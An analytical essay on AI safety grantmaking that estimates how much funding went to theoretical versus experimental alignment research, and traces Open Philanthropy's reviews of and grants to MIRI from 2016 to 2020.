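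This is a fall of 83% in two years, but it doesn't measure the change in funding for theory. The figures cover every technical grant except those for evaluations, so they also include interpretability, robustness, training programmes and general support for groups that run experiments. Barnes had a cluster for theory but didn't give a total for it in his write-up. He worried that the funder spent mostly on work that might be useful later, such as training people and measuring risks, and too little on making AI systems safe. He put theory in the neglected group, along with interpretability and control, and didn't compare it with experiments.

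### What the 2022 peak consisted of

The non-policy AI grants on Open Philanthropy's list for 2022 add up to about $61 million, close to Barnes's figure. Four grants, none of them for theory, account for almost $44 million of this. Open Philanthropy gave $14.5 million to a group of projects on deep learning, $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI and their effects, $10.7 million to Redwood Research, and $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that combines research with public advocacy.

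The clearest theory grants of the year were two general support grants to Christiano's group ARC, totaling $1.5 million. Technical grants other than evaluations fell by $51.3 million between 2022 and Barnes's projection for 2024. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding theory altogether, the loss of ARC's money would explain about 3% of that fall. Nearly all the rest must have come from lower funding for experiments, forecasting and training.

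Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that the funder had supported too little technical work over the previous year or two. He blamed a shortage of staff to evaluate grants, partly because they were hard to hire, which had nothing to do with the type of research. He added that when the funder had looked for opportunities it was missing, it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

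The fall in the total can't show whether this shortage hurt theory more than experiments.

### Money missing from the count

Max Nadeau replied to Barnes on behalf of Open Philanthropy's technical grantmakers. He agreed with most of the analysis but called $28 million a modest underestimate, because the year had two months left and the funder had approved some grants it hadn't yet posted. He also thought evaluations could make AI safer indirectly, because evidence of what a model can do may persuade people to put more effort into safeguards.

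Barnes's projection for 2024 is about equal to ten months of grants scaled up to twelve, so it seems to allow for the two missing months. It doesn't allow for the unposted grants, which may have been large. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of events and grants in the field, notes that Open Philanthropy itself put its 2024 technical spending at about $50 million.

That would leave $22 million that Barnes couldn't classify. If all of it went to evaluations, evaluations received 82% of the year's money, and other technical grants fell by 86% from 2022. If none of it did, evaluations received 38%, and other technical grants fell by half. Other technical grants fell in either case, but the size of the decline is very uncertain.

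Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy also paid for a lot of technical training under a separate heading for building the field's capacity. Barnes's filter excluded those grants, and it would also have excluded some research. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list that includes grants from early 2025, has an $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin called "AI Safety Research", filed under global catastrophic risks. That title doesn't show what kind of research the grant funded, whereas a second grant to the same university is recognizable as theory because its title mentions computational complexity theory.

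Some of Open Philanthropy's money reached researchers through other funds. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, by Stephen McAleese, estimates that the Long-Term Future Fund spent about $5 million on AI safety in 2022 and reports that about 40% of the fund's income that year came from Open Philanthropy. On those figures, about $2 million of Open Philanthropy's money went to AI safety through the fund, more than Open Philanthropy gave ARC directly. Theorists who lived on the fund's grants were partly supported by Open Philanthropy but don't appear in its list of grants.

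### One programme with three totals

Old entries also change. For example, Open Philanthropy funded deep learning projects in April 2022 that it had found through an open call, and the total listed for that programme differs depending on when one looked it up.

| Version | Total |
|---|---|
| Original page | $14,459,002 |
| Updated in March 2024 | $15,700,072 |
| Updated in May 2025 | $16,604,737 |

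The lowest figure is from Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), the middle one is from a later version by Open Philanthropy, and the highest is from its main backer, Good Ventures. The increase of $2.1 million is larger than Open Philanthropy's total grants to ARC in 2022. Theory's share of that year's grants is therefore slightly lower when measured in 2025 than in 2022, even though both counts include the same theory grants.

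The 2025 version of the page also replaces four of the 24 recipients named in the original with four university researchers. One of the four removed is James Payor, whose theoretical research the Survival and Flourishing Fund later supported. His absence doesn't prove that he returned or lost any money, because the pages don't explain the changes and both use the word "include", so the lists may be incomplete.

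The programme made up a quarter of Barnes's total for 2022 but has only one entry in the database. The pages group the two dozen recipients under headings such as interpretability and truthful AI, without giving any amounts. The records therefore don't show whether any recipient used the money to prove theorems about neural networks.

### Steady money and a falling share

Suppose funders give theorists $4 million a year while total technical funding grows from $20 million to $60 million. Theory's share falls from

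$$\frac{4}{20} = 20\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{4}{60} \approx 6.7\%$$

although no theorist has lost a grant. If a theorist costs $200,000 a year, the $4 million supports 20 of them throughout. To keep theory at 20%, funders would have had to spend $12 million and find 40 more theorists. The totals would look the same whether funders turned away 40 capable applicants or never heard from any.

In 2017, a $30 million grant to OpenAI cut theory's share of Open Philanthropy's technical funding by two thirds, although it took no money from MIRI and was not tied to experiments. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts Open Philanthropy's technical grants that year at $43.2 million. MIRI received $3.75 million, which was 9% of the total and would have been 28% without the OpenAI grant.

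Theory's share of funding can also rise without any new support. If Open Philanthropy's spending on theory had stayed at $1.5 million from 2022 to 2024, theory's share of the non-evaluation grants Barnes counted would have risen from about 2% to 14%, only because spending on the other grants fell. A critic who looked only at that share would conclude that the funder had become more supportive of theory.

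The same arithmetic affects counts of events. In the *Genealogy* dataset, philosophy, agent foundations and related subjects account for 67% of recorded events from 2005 to 2013 (six of nine) and only 6% from 2024 to mid-2026 (about five of at least 82). The number of these events is therefore almost the same in both periods, although the second is much shorter. But the dataset covers recent years in much more detail, so neither the counts nor the percentages show whether theory grew or shrank.

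### A rough series for theory

We can estimate theory's share of funding for a few of the years by classifying each grant according to its recipient's research. A grant counts as theory if most of the recipient's alignment research at the time was theoretical. We classify general support by the recipient's main research. If the recipient did a lot of both theory and experiments, the grant counts as disputed, and we give theory's share as a range that runs from counting none of the disputed money as theory to counting all of it.

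The main dispute is whether to count grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley in 2016, as funding for theory or for experiments. Its researchers developed the theory that treats a human and a robot as players in a game, but they also trained and tested systems.

| Year | Theory | Disputed | Technical total | Theory's share |
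|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.5 million (MIRI) | $5.6 million (CHAI) | $6.6 million | 8% to 93% |
| 2017 | $3.75 million (MIRI) | | $43.2 million | 9% |
| 2022 | $1.5 million (ARC) | $1.1 million (CHAI) | $62.1 million | 2% to 4% |

The totals for 2016 and 2017 come from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, and the total for 2022 comes from Barnes, who left out evaluations. The two sources' definitions of technical work differ slightly. The table also does not cover the years in which Open Philanthropy made its later grants to MIRI, and it may miss small grants with uninformative names.

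Counting CHAI as theory raises theory's share of the largest funder's technical programme in 2016 from a small part to nearly all of it. People who remember funders supporting theory and people who say the largest funder never much liked it could therefore both cite that year. By 2022, the total had grown so much that the classification of CHAI hardly matters, and theory's share was low under any reasonable classification.

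The table records money when Open Philanthropy awarded it, often years before the recipient spent it. MIRI's 2017 grant provided $1.25 million a year for three years, so the table understates MIRI's funding in 2018, when the money was still arriving. McAleese gives the example of an $11 million grant to CHAI in 2021 that was meant to last five years. A table of awards counts the full amount in 2021, while a table of spending would show $2.2 million a year until about 2026.

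ARC is harder to classify than it looks. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, the funder described the larger grant as supporting research on alignment techniques that developers could adopt in existing machine learning systems. Someone sorting grants by that description might well have called it empirical. ARC also housed the evaluation team that later became METR, and general support could pay for both theory and evaluations. If half of the larger grant went to evaluations, the confirmed total for theory in 2022 would fall from $1.5 million to about $0.9 million.

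Other grants pay for both kinds of work by design. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* is a $100,000 grant for "empirical and theoretical research", though its title mentions neither. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 for a contest on the shutdown problem, the problem of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards — Shutdown Problem Contest*, entrants could propose ways of designing or training such systems, so the winners might have been theorists, experimenters or both.

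How Timaeus is classified makes the biggest difference in the early 2025 list. It received $1,557,000 for operating expenses, slightly more than ARC got in 2022. By the rule above, Timaeus is mainly an experimental group, but someone who counts it as theory because of its advanced mathematics will conclude that Open Philanthropy's support for theory had not fallen since 2022.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund by type

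The Survival and Flourishing Fund names every recipient and amount, which makes its rounds easier to sort. It announced recommendations for $19.0 million in grants in 2024 and $34.3 million in 2025. Most of the money went to policy, biosecurity, journalism and other causes. The table covers the technical groups whose main work is reasonably clear.

| Type of work | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | $0.30 million | $1.67 million |
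| Mixed or disputed | $0.69 million | $1.20 million |
| Experiments other than evaluations | $0.52 million | $1.02 million |
| Evaluations | $1.04 million | $1.68 million |
| Total | $2.55 million | $5.57 million |

In 2024, the theory money went to ARC and to a research programme led by Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI. In 2025, it went to Eisenstat, John Wentworth, his collaborator David Lorell, James Payor, Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL and the Agent Foundations Field Network. The mixed groups are Timaeus, the Prague group ACS, the Topos Institute (applied category theory) and, in 2024, Simplex, which develops mathematical theories of what happens inside neural networks. FAR.AI received most of the money for experiments, and Palisade Research received most of the money for evaluations.

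The fund's spending on theory rose more than fivefold in a year, while its total spending per round less than doubled. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, especially since six or seven people received nearly all of the theory money. Theory's share of the money that was sorted by category also depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently.

| Way of counting | Theory's share in 2024 | Theory's share in 2025 |
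|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 12% | 30% |
| Mixed groups count as theory | 39% | 52% |
| Evaluations left out | 20% | 43% |
| Evaluations left out, mixed groups count as theory | 66% | 74% |
| MIRI's general support counts as theory | 14% | 46% |
| Center for AI Safety counts as experiments | 8% | 28% |

For both 2024 and 2025, one could conclude either that experimenters got most of the money or that theorists did. The share rises from 2024 to 2025 in every row, so the increase is a more robust finding than any particular percentage.

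By 2025, MIRI had turned to policy and communications, so its $1.6 million of general support shouldn't count as theory. An analyst who knew only MIRI's history could easily count it, which would raise theory's share from 30% to 46%. The Center for AI Safety is harder to classify because we can't tell from general support how much it spent on research. It received $1.1 million in 2024, more than all the theorists and clearly experimental groups combined.

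The table omits a few small projects whose names suggest theoretical work, such as Live Theory, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute and AGI Inherent Non-Safety. The fund gave each of them general support, and its announcements don't describe their research. They received between $53,000 and $135,000 each, which is much less than Palisade received but not small compared with Eisenstat's $103,000 in 2024.

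In 2025, the fund promised $9.7 million of the $34.3 million as matching pledges, which recipients could collect only by raising money from other donors. FAR.AI, METR and Palisade each received more than three quarters of their awards in this form. None of the clearly theoretical grants had such a condition. Excluding the matching pledges raises theory's share of the sorted total for 2025 from 30% to 57%.

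Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund's annual total is uncertain. Its 2024 announcement gives $19.0 million in recommended grants, but *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives $24.0 million for that year, and a copy of the fund's home page kept by Longterm Wiki gives $41 million. The higher figures may include programmes other than the fund's main round. Any share calculated from the 2024 total can therefore vary by a factor of two, depending on which figure is used.

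### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund's spending is the hardest to divide between theory and experiments, and its small size makes it easy to overlook. McAleese found that its median grant was $23,000, compared with $265,000 for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. He estimated that $7.7 million of the $14.6 million it had granted since it began, or 53%, went to AI safety. That $7.7 million is about half of what Open Philanthropy spent on one deep learning programme in 2022.

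There is no reliable total for how much of the $7.7 million went to theory. The fund described its grants in more detail than larger funders did, but many of them had several purposes. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) lists 13 grants worth $488,350, including two that could only be assigned wholly to theory or to experiments by guessing. Tushant Jha received $40,000 to work on AI alignment and broad strategic questions about humanity's future, and to train for a change of career. Sofia Jativa Vega received $7,700 to develop a project on inferring people's mental models from their behaviour, which she could have pursued using mathematics, trained systems or human volunteers.

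The Long-Term Future Fund grew quickly. Its *May 2021* (2021) reports $1.65 million in grants since November 2020, compared with $1.4 million in all of 2020, and McAleese puts the fund's total for 2022 at about $10 million. Even if theorists' share of its grants had halved between 2020 and 2022, the amount they received would have more than tripled.

The Long-Term Future Fund also mattered more to individual researchers than its spending suggests. It spent $5 million on AI safety in 2022, enough for about 135 grants at the average size of about $37,000. Redwood, a single organization, received an award of $10.7 million, more than twice that total. A small change in whom the fund supported could therefore have affected dozens of independent theorists while barely changing theory's share of the field's money.

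### All the main funders in 2022

Adding up McAleese's estimates gives a total for the main philanthropic funders in 2022, when Barnes's series is highest. These funders include the FTX Future Fund, which was financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed when the exchange went bankrupt that November.

| Funder | AI safety grants | Identifiable theory grants |
|---|---|---|
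| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | $1.5 million to ARC |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million | $2.2 million to ARC |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5 million | Unsorted |
| Total | $117 million | $5.2 million |

The identifiable theory grants make up about 4% of the total. This is a rough minimum, though some of ARC's money may have paid for evaluations. If all of the Long-Term Future Fund's AI safety money had also gone to theorists, the share would be 9%. Theory probably received between 4% and 9% of philanthropic money, unless larger grants to universities included a good deal more.

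The $117 million includes policy work and some double counting, because Open Philanthropy helped finance the Long-Term Future Fund. McAleese also estimated that AI companies spent about $32 million a year on their safety teams (range: $19 million to $54 million). Adding his main estimate to the total lowers the share of identifiable theory grants to 3.5%.

ARC received about 70% of the identifiable theory money, from two funders with very different procedures. In 2022, a theorist at ARC had little trouble getting support, while an unknown theorist elsewhere depended mostly on small grants. This difference is not visible in an average for all theory funding, and it matters because the charge concerns people who had nothing to show yet.

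The FTX bankruptcy removed a funder that had just made one of the largest theory grants of the year. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* can trace only $18.7 million of the fund's AI safety grants by name, and adds that some recipients had to return money. The totals don't show whether Levine's grant survived. Any theorist who lost support this way lost it because an exchange failed, not because of a judgement about research.

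### Larger datasets and public money

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts $763.6 million in grants, far more than Barnes or McAleese, but it is less useful for comparing types of research. Its 79 entries average almost $10 million each, and some cover whole government programmes, so grants to individual theorists are much too small to show up.

The dataset also has obvious gaps. It lists $1.04 million in interpretability grants over the whole period, from which the author concludes that the subject receives far more attention from researchers than its funding would predict. Open Philanthropy's early 2025 grant to Timaeus alone was larger than that. Agent foundations has the opposite result, with more money than its number of preprints would predict. But the author notes that few preprints used the term before 2024, even though the research is much older. Searching for the term therefore misses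 most of the papers and makes funding look large relative to the field's output, so the result seems to be weak evidence against the charge that the field was underfunded.

In 2025, a single award can again outweigh all the others. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others for both research and field-building. FAR.AI, a mainly experimental organization, secured more in a year than the total of all the technical grants Barnes found for 2024. Because several funders contributed and promised money for future years, an analyst could assign parts of it to different funders, years or types of work.

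The philanthropic lists mostly leave out public money. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which had grown to £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants. Including that money could noticeably change theory's share, depending on who the recipients are.

The totals depend more on how one classifies Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* values at $74 million. The programme aims for mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely, and it has funded both mathematicians and people who build software. The $74 million is a budget, so the agency may not have spent it all. But it is 44 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave clearly theoretical researchers in 2025, and even a tenth of it would exceed all the identifiable theory grants of 2022.

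## Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI about $14.6 million in general support. It explained the first grant at length and published many of the reviews behind it. These documents give the funder's reasons, which grant totals don't show. MIRI's work was as theoretical as any in the field and as hard for an outsider to judge, so a measurability requirement should have hurt MIRI more than almost any other organization.

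### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research especially difficult to evaluate, so it set up a review of five papers and results that MIRI considered noteworthy. All five were in agent foundations. Four dealt with uncertainty about mathematical facts, and one of these was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth dealt with programs that reason about programs like themselves.

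Two of the funder's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. MIRI presented logical induction in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, and both wrote reviews of it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safer AI. Staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

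*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an email in which another programme officer, Nick Beckstead, explained how the academics' and advisers' jobs differed. The academics would judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The advisers would judge how far the papers advanced MIRI's own agenda and how much it would help with the risk from AI to do more work like this. The advisers' form, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), labels the section on significance for safety "most important" and makes comments on novelty, technical quality and difficulty optional.

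Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, comparing the output it reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It also concluded that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support, but called this conclusion particularly tentative. The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

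### A paper that impressed its reviewer

The paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar is the best test of whether the advisers cared more about quality or relevance. It deals with systems that can rewrite their own code, such as an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version of itself, the system needs a proof that the new version will also keep the rule and will require the same proof for its successor. This is difficult because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent logical system of the kind needed here can't prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar used a stronger assumption for each further layer of checking, and built software that could handle as many layers as the assumptions allowed.

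The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This adviser expected AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb. If theorem-proving AI did arrive, the adviser thought, it would probably come much later and there would be easier ways around the problem. The other adviser had similar doubts about relevance but found the paper about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed.

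Open Philanthropy struggled to find a qualified reviewer for this paper, and neither adviser felt well placed to judge its technical merit. The expert who did review it praised it, so the remaining doubts were about its relevance rather than its quality.

The other two papers with public reviews did worse. One gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them. For example, if two statements can't both be true, their probabilities never add up to more than 1. An outside reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but couldn't see why anyone should want these particular properties. An adviser objected that the paper was about what a reasoner will eventually conclude, whereas real systems act after limited thought.

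That adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning. Q-learning, a common method for training systems by trial and error, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Double Q-learning corrects this bias and had already improved the performance of real systems. The comparison favours work with a visible practical benefit, but the adviser's reason was that overconfidence in a system people use is closer to a safety problem.

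The remaining paper was about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof that MIRI could probably repair, and MIRI later published clarifications. Another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Reviewers could clearly check this kind of theory, down to individual steps in a proof, but they found it much harder to say what it was for.

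### MIRI's advance predictions

Nate Soares had sent Beckstead his probabilities for the outside reviewers' verdicts before the reviews came in. The table compares these predictions with Open Philanthropy's summary and the published reviews.

| Subject of the paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logically consistent probabilities | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| Computations with delayed results | 35% | 57% | 8% | Unimpressed, with doubts about the proofs |
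| Vanessa Kosoy's optimal predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Software that reasons about its own proofs | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressed |

MIRI also predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If this was true, bad reviews were weak evidence. By Bayes's rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{progress} \mid \text{bad reviews})}{P(\text{no progress} \mid \text{bad reviews})} = \frac{P(\text{progress})}{P(\text{no progress})} \times \frac{P(\text{bad reviews} \mid \text{progress})}{P(\text{bad reviews} \mid \text{no progress})}$$

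Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made progress. If bad reviews were 85% likely if MIRI had made progress and 95% likely if it hadn't, they should lower the funder's estimate only to 47%. If good work would usually have impressed the reviewers, so that bad reviews were only 40% likely if MIRI had made progress and still 95% likely if it hadn't, the estimate should fall to 30%.

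A group that had made no progress would also have had a motive to predict bad reviews and explain them in advance. The reviewers did praise the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, which Soares had given only a 10% chance of a good verdict. Soares also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the paper on delayed results incorrect, but a reviewer then found real gaps in its proof. The reviews were therefore more informative than MIRI had expected, at least about the quality of the mathematics.

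Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a deeper objection in comments that Soares reproduces. He argued that the techniques that eventually make AI safe will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think they could have found them too. He saw a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, reviewers who ask how hard a result would be to reproduce are measuring something close to the opposite of progress. This is a strong argument against relying on academic reviewers, but it also leaves a funder with almost no way to discover that a research programme is failing.

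MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. It pointed out that the papers on consistent probabilities and delayed results had led directly to logical induction. Their value lay in showing that the obvious method for respecting logical relations conflicted with the obvious method for learning from patterns, and logical induction did both. A reviewer who saw only one of the papers could easily miss this. MIRI conceded that it might have explained the results poorly, or that their importance might have been inherently hard to judge from the papers alone.

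One critic of MIRI found it hard to imagine a fairer evaluation, since two of the people involved had worked with MIRI before and one had spent over 100 hours on the question. Soares replied that he had communicated badly. Partway through the evaluation, Dewey had written up his understanding so far, which showed that many of MIRI's ideas had not come across.

In his written response, Soares also described what he saw as his main disagreement with the advisers. He was more pessimistic than they were about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI comes first. Both disagreements are about the relevance of MIRI's research, so a perfect measure of its progress would not have resolved them.

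### Reasons for half a million dollars

MIRI could have used about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against giving that much, mainly because of its strong reservations about agent foundations, and gave $500,000 for one year instead. It thought one could argue for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one it felt would accurately signal its attitude.

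Open Philanthropy had several reasons for giving MIRI anything at all. It might have been wrong about the research, which few people were clearly qualified to assess. If so, funding MIRI could be very valuable, because traditional funders were unlikely to support it. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's unusual pessimism about standard methods, its early work in drawing attention to alignment, and the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

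In this decision, the difficulty of evaluating theory made the funder cautious about a large grant, but it was also a reason to make a small one, because the funder's negative verdict was itself uncertain. Under a strict measurability requirement, the funder would have made no grant.

Open Philanthropy expected that supporting MIRI again in two years would require a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from MIRI's new machine learning agenda, or some other kind of positive impact. "Easier-to-evaluate" described the case for relevance, so checkable theorems alone wouldn't have been enough. Theorists could fairly object to that wording, although MIRI could also qualify in the other two ways.

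Open Philanthropy thought it might rate the machine learning agenda more highly. That agenda was also theoretical, so a higher rating would not necessarily show a preference for experiments. The funder wanted theory closer to the systems it expected people to build, and it wasn't sure MIRI would be good at this, since only one recent recruit had much hands-on experience with machine learning.

The funder's leaders had also become less attached to measurement. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, executive director Holden Karnofsky recalls that he used to think MIRI's staff and supporters resisted measurable tests of their views without good reason. He had believed that useful work depended on feedback from many rounds of trial and adjustment. Reading history partly changed his mind. Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, for example, had produced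 great value with little competition or accountability. By 2016 he still preferred work with good feedback but no longer thought feedback was essential.

The published account may be more polite than the discussions behind it. MIRI's staff read it before publication, and the people who investigated the grant didn't write it. But Open Philanthropy said publicly that it remained unconvinced by MIRI's core work, so it was probably not hiding a milder objection about measurement.

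### Dewey's 20% and 10%

In 2017, Dewey published his own assessment of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the core of agent foundations. He summarized the argument for it roughly as follows. At some point people may no longer be able to correct an advanced AI system. If they build it without understanding how it should reason, they will make many design mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. Researchers should therefore find a satisfying account of reasoning first.

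Soares mostly accepted this summary but put the point about mistakes differently. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, this small choice was still a major source of security flaws.

Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would describe the first advanced AI systems. Researchers already had AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and he knew of no case where a theory like this had helped anyone fix, explain or design a real system. He also thought MIRI's work should have won over more AI researchers by then if it were good basic science.

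He estimated about a 20% chance that the theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, if it became highly developed and others did relatively little alignment research. The second condition was unrealistic, because other approaches were already under way. He thought the most promising was training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. He was about 75% confident that this and other research was more promising than MIRI's. If that research succeeded, MIRI's theory would have little left to add, so he lowered his estimate to about 10%, which he considered the relevant figure for decisions.

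Both estimates assume that the theory succeeds on its own terms, so Dewey's main doubt was about relevance.

Dewey's reliance on other researchers' opinions is harder to classify. A theory can be relevant without being popular, and Dewey thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance that few professional philosophers had taken up. He considered whether outsiders had also overlooked good work in the rest of MIRI's theory because it was poorly communicated. He rejected that explanation because experts who had looked closely at the decision theory tended to be impressed, whereas the advisers who had looked closely at the rest were not.

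All four advisers, though, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a leading statement of the machine learning approach, so they were not neutral judges of which approach would win. Their knowledge of deep learning made them well qualified to say whether MIRI's theory applied to it, but probably also more inclined to expect their own kind of work to succeed.

Dewey expected most of the benefit of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks from advanced AI, and a theory that few AI researchers liked would attract fewer such people. On the other hand, nobody else was likely to fund this kind of work, and MIRI could use the money immediately. Dewey was excited to support some of the work, but he thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

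### One enthusiastic review

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, raising its yearly support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy said it was acting sooner than expected largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

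Open Philanthropy's second reason was that it had by then recommended several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

Of all the grants, this one best supports the charge that work suffered because it was hard to judge. After hearing its advisers' opinions, the funder was still sceptical, on balance, of the value of MIRI's research. The main change was that it had become more confident in the research's technical quality, and it raised its yearly support to two and a half times the previous level. Some of its caution in 2016 must therefore have come from difficulty in evaluating the work.

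But logical induction already existed in 2016, when Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. MIRI had since written it up, and a new review by someone whose judgement Open Philanthropy trusted made the funder more confident that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. An endorsement like this is harder to get than a checkable result. MIRI could wait for one because it had other donors, whereas a theorist on a six-month grant would probably have run out of money first.

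The harm to MIRI seems to have been modest. If $1.5 million a year would have paid for four to six researchers, the extra $750,000 a year would have paid for two or three. MIRI went without that money for about a year. It had around ten researchers, so two or three more would have mattered, but only if MIRI could have found them. When it had plenty of money later in 2017, it spent much less than it raised.

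A critical review could also have cost MIRI other donations, but its 2016 income from sources other than Open Philanthropy was within its forecast of $1.6 million to $2 million. Near the end of its autumn fundraiser, MIRI had collected about $1.02 million of this, and one observer suspected that the review had put donors off. By the end of the year, MIRI's total income was $2.29 million, or about $1.8 million without the $500,000 grant.

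### Larger grants with shorter explanations

The new grant had a fundraising condition. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to provide more than 50% of an organization's funding, so that the organization wouldn't depend on it too heavily.

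MIRI also received two smaller grants for other purposes. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018) records a $150,000 grant in June 2018 to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety. Open Philanthropy also sent $100,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, a separate project on strategic questions about AI.

From 2019, a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers decided how much MIRI would get. Its members reviewed material from several large grantees in the effective altruism community and voted on how to divide a fixed budget, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. In *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had struggled to understand each grantee's strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough, and that it wasn't providing as much oversight and vetting as it would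 have liked.

The committee's first grant to MIRI was $2,112,500 over two years (MIRI (2019)). In November 2019, Open Philanthropy increased it by $540,000 to $2,652,500 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019)). The grant page lists planned workshops, internships and a summer fellows programme as well as research. It gives little justification for the amount, except that Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

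In 2020, the committee settled on $7,703,750 over two years, more than half of all the general support MIRI received from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy again said the pros and cons were similar to those it had described earlier. About $1.46 million was to come from a new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI later reported that the partnership had fallen through and that other funders had covered the amount.

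| Period | Open Philanthropy's support per year | MIRI's yearly budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.50 million | About $2 million | 25% |
| 2018 | $1.40 million | $2.5 million (conservative estimate) | 56% |
| 2019 | $2.31 million | | |
| 2020–2021 | $4.38 million | About $7.3 million | 60% |

The table shows what MIRI received or expected each year, with large awards spread over their terms. The 2018 figure includes the retraining grant, the 2019 figure excludes the November increase, and the last row includes the second half of the 2019 grant. I derived the budget in that row from MIRI's estimate that the money would cover roughly 60% of it.

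Open Philanthropy's yearly support for MIRI rose almost ninefold from 2016 to 2020. By 2019 it was higher than the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016, and by 2020 it was nearly three times that amount. Open Philanthropy also exceeded its usual limit of half an organization's budget.

MIRI's work had not become easier to check in the meantime, since MIRI now kept much of its research private. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. It then increased its support while describing much the same pros and cons. A firm requirement for measurable results would have led it to reduce support instead.

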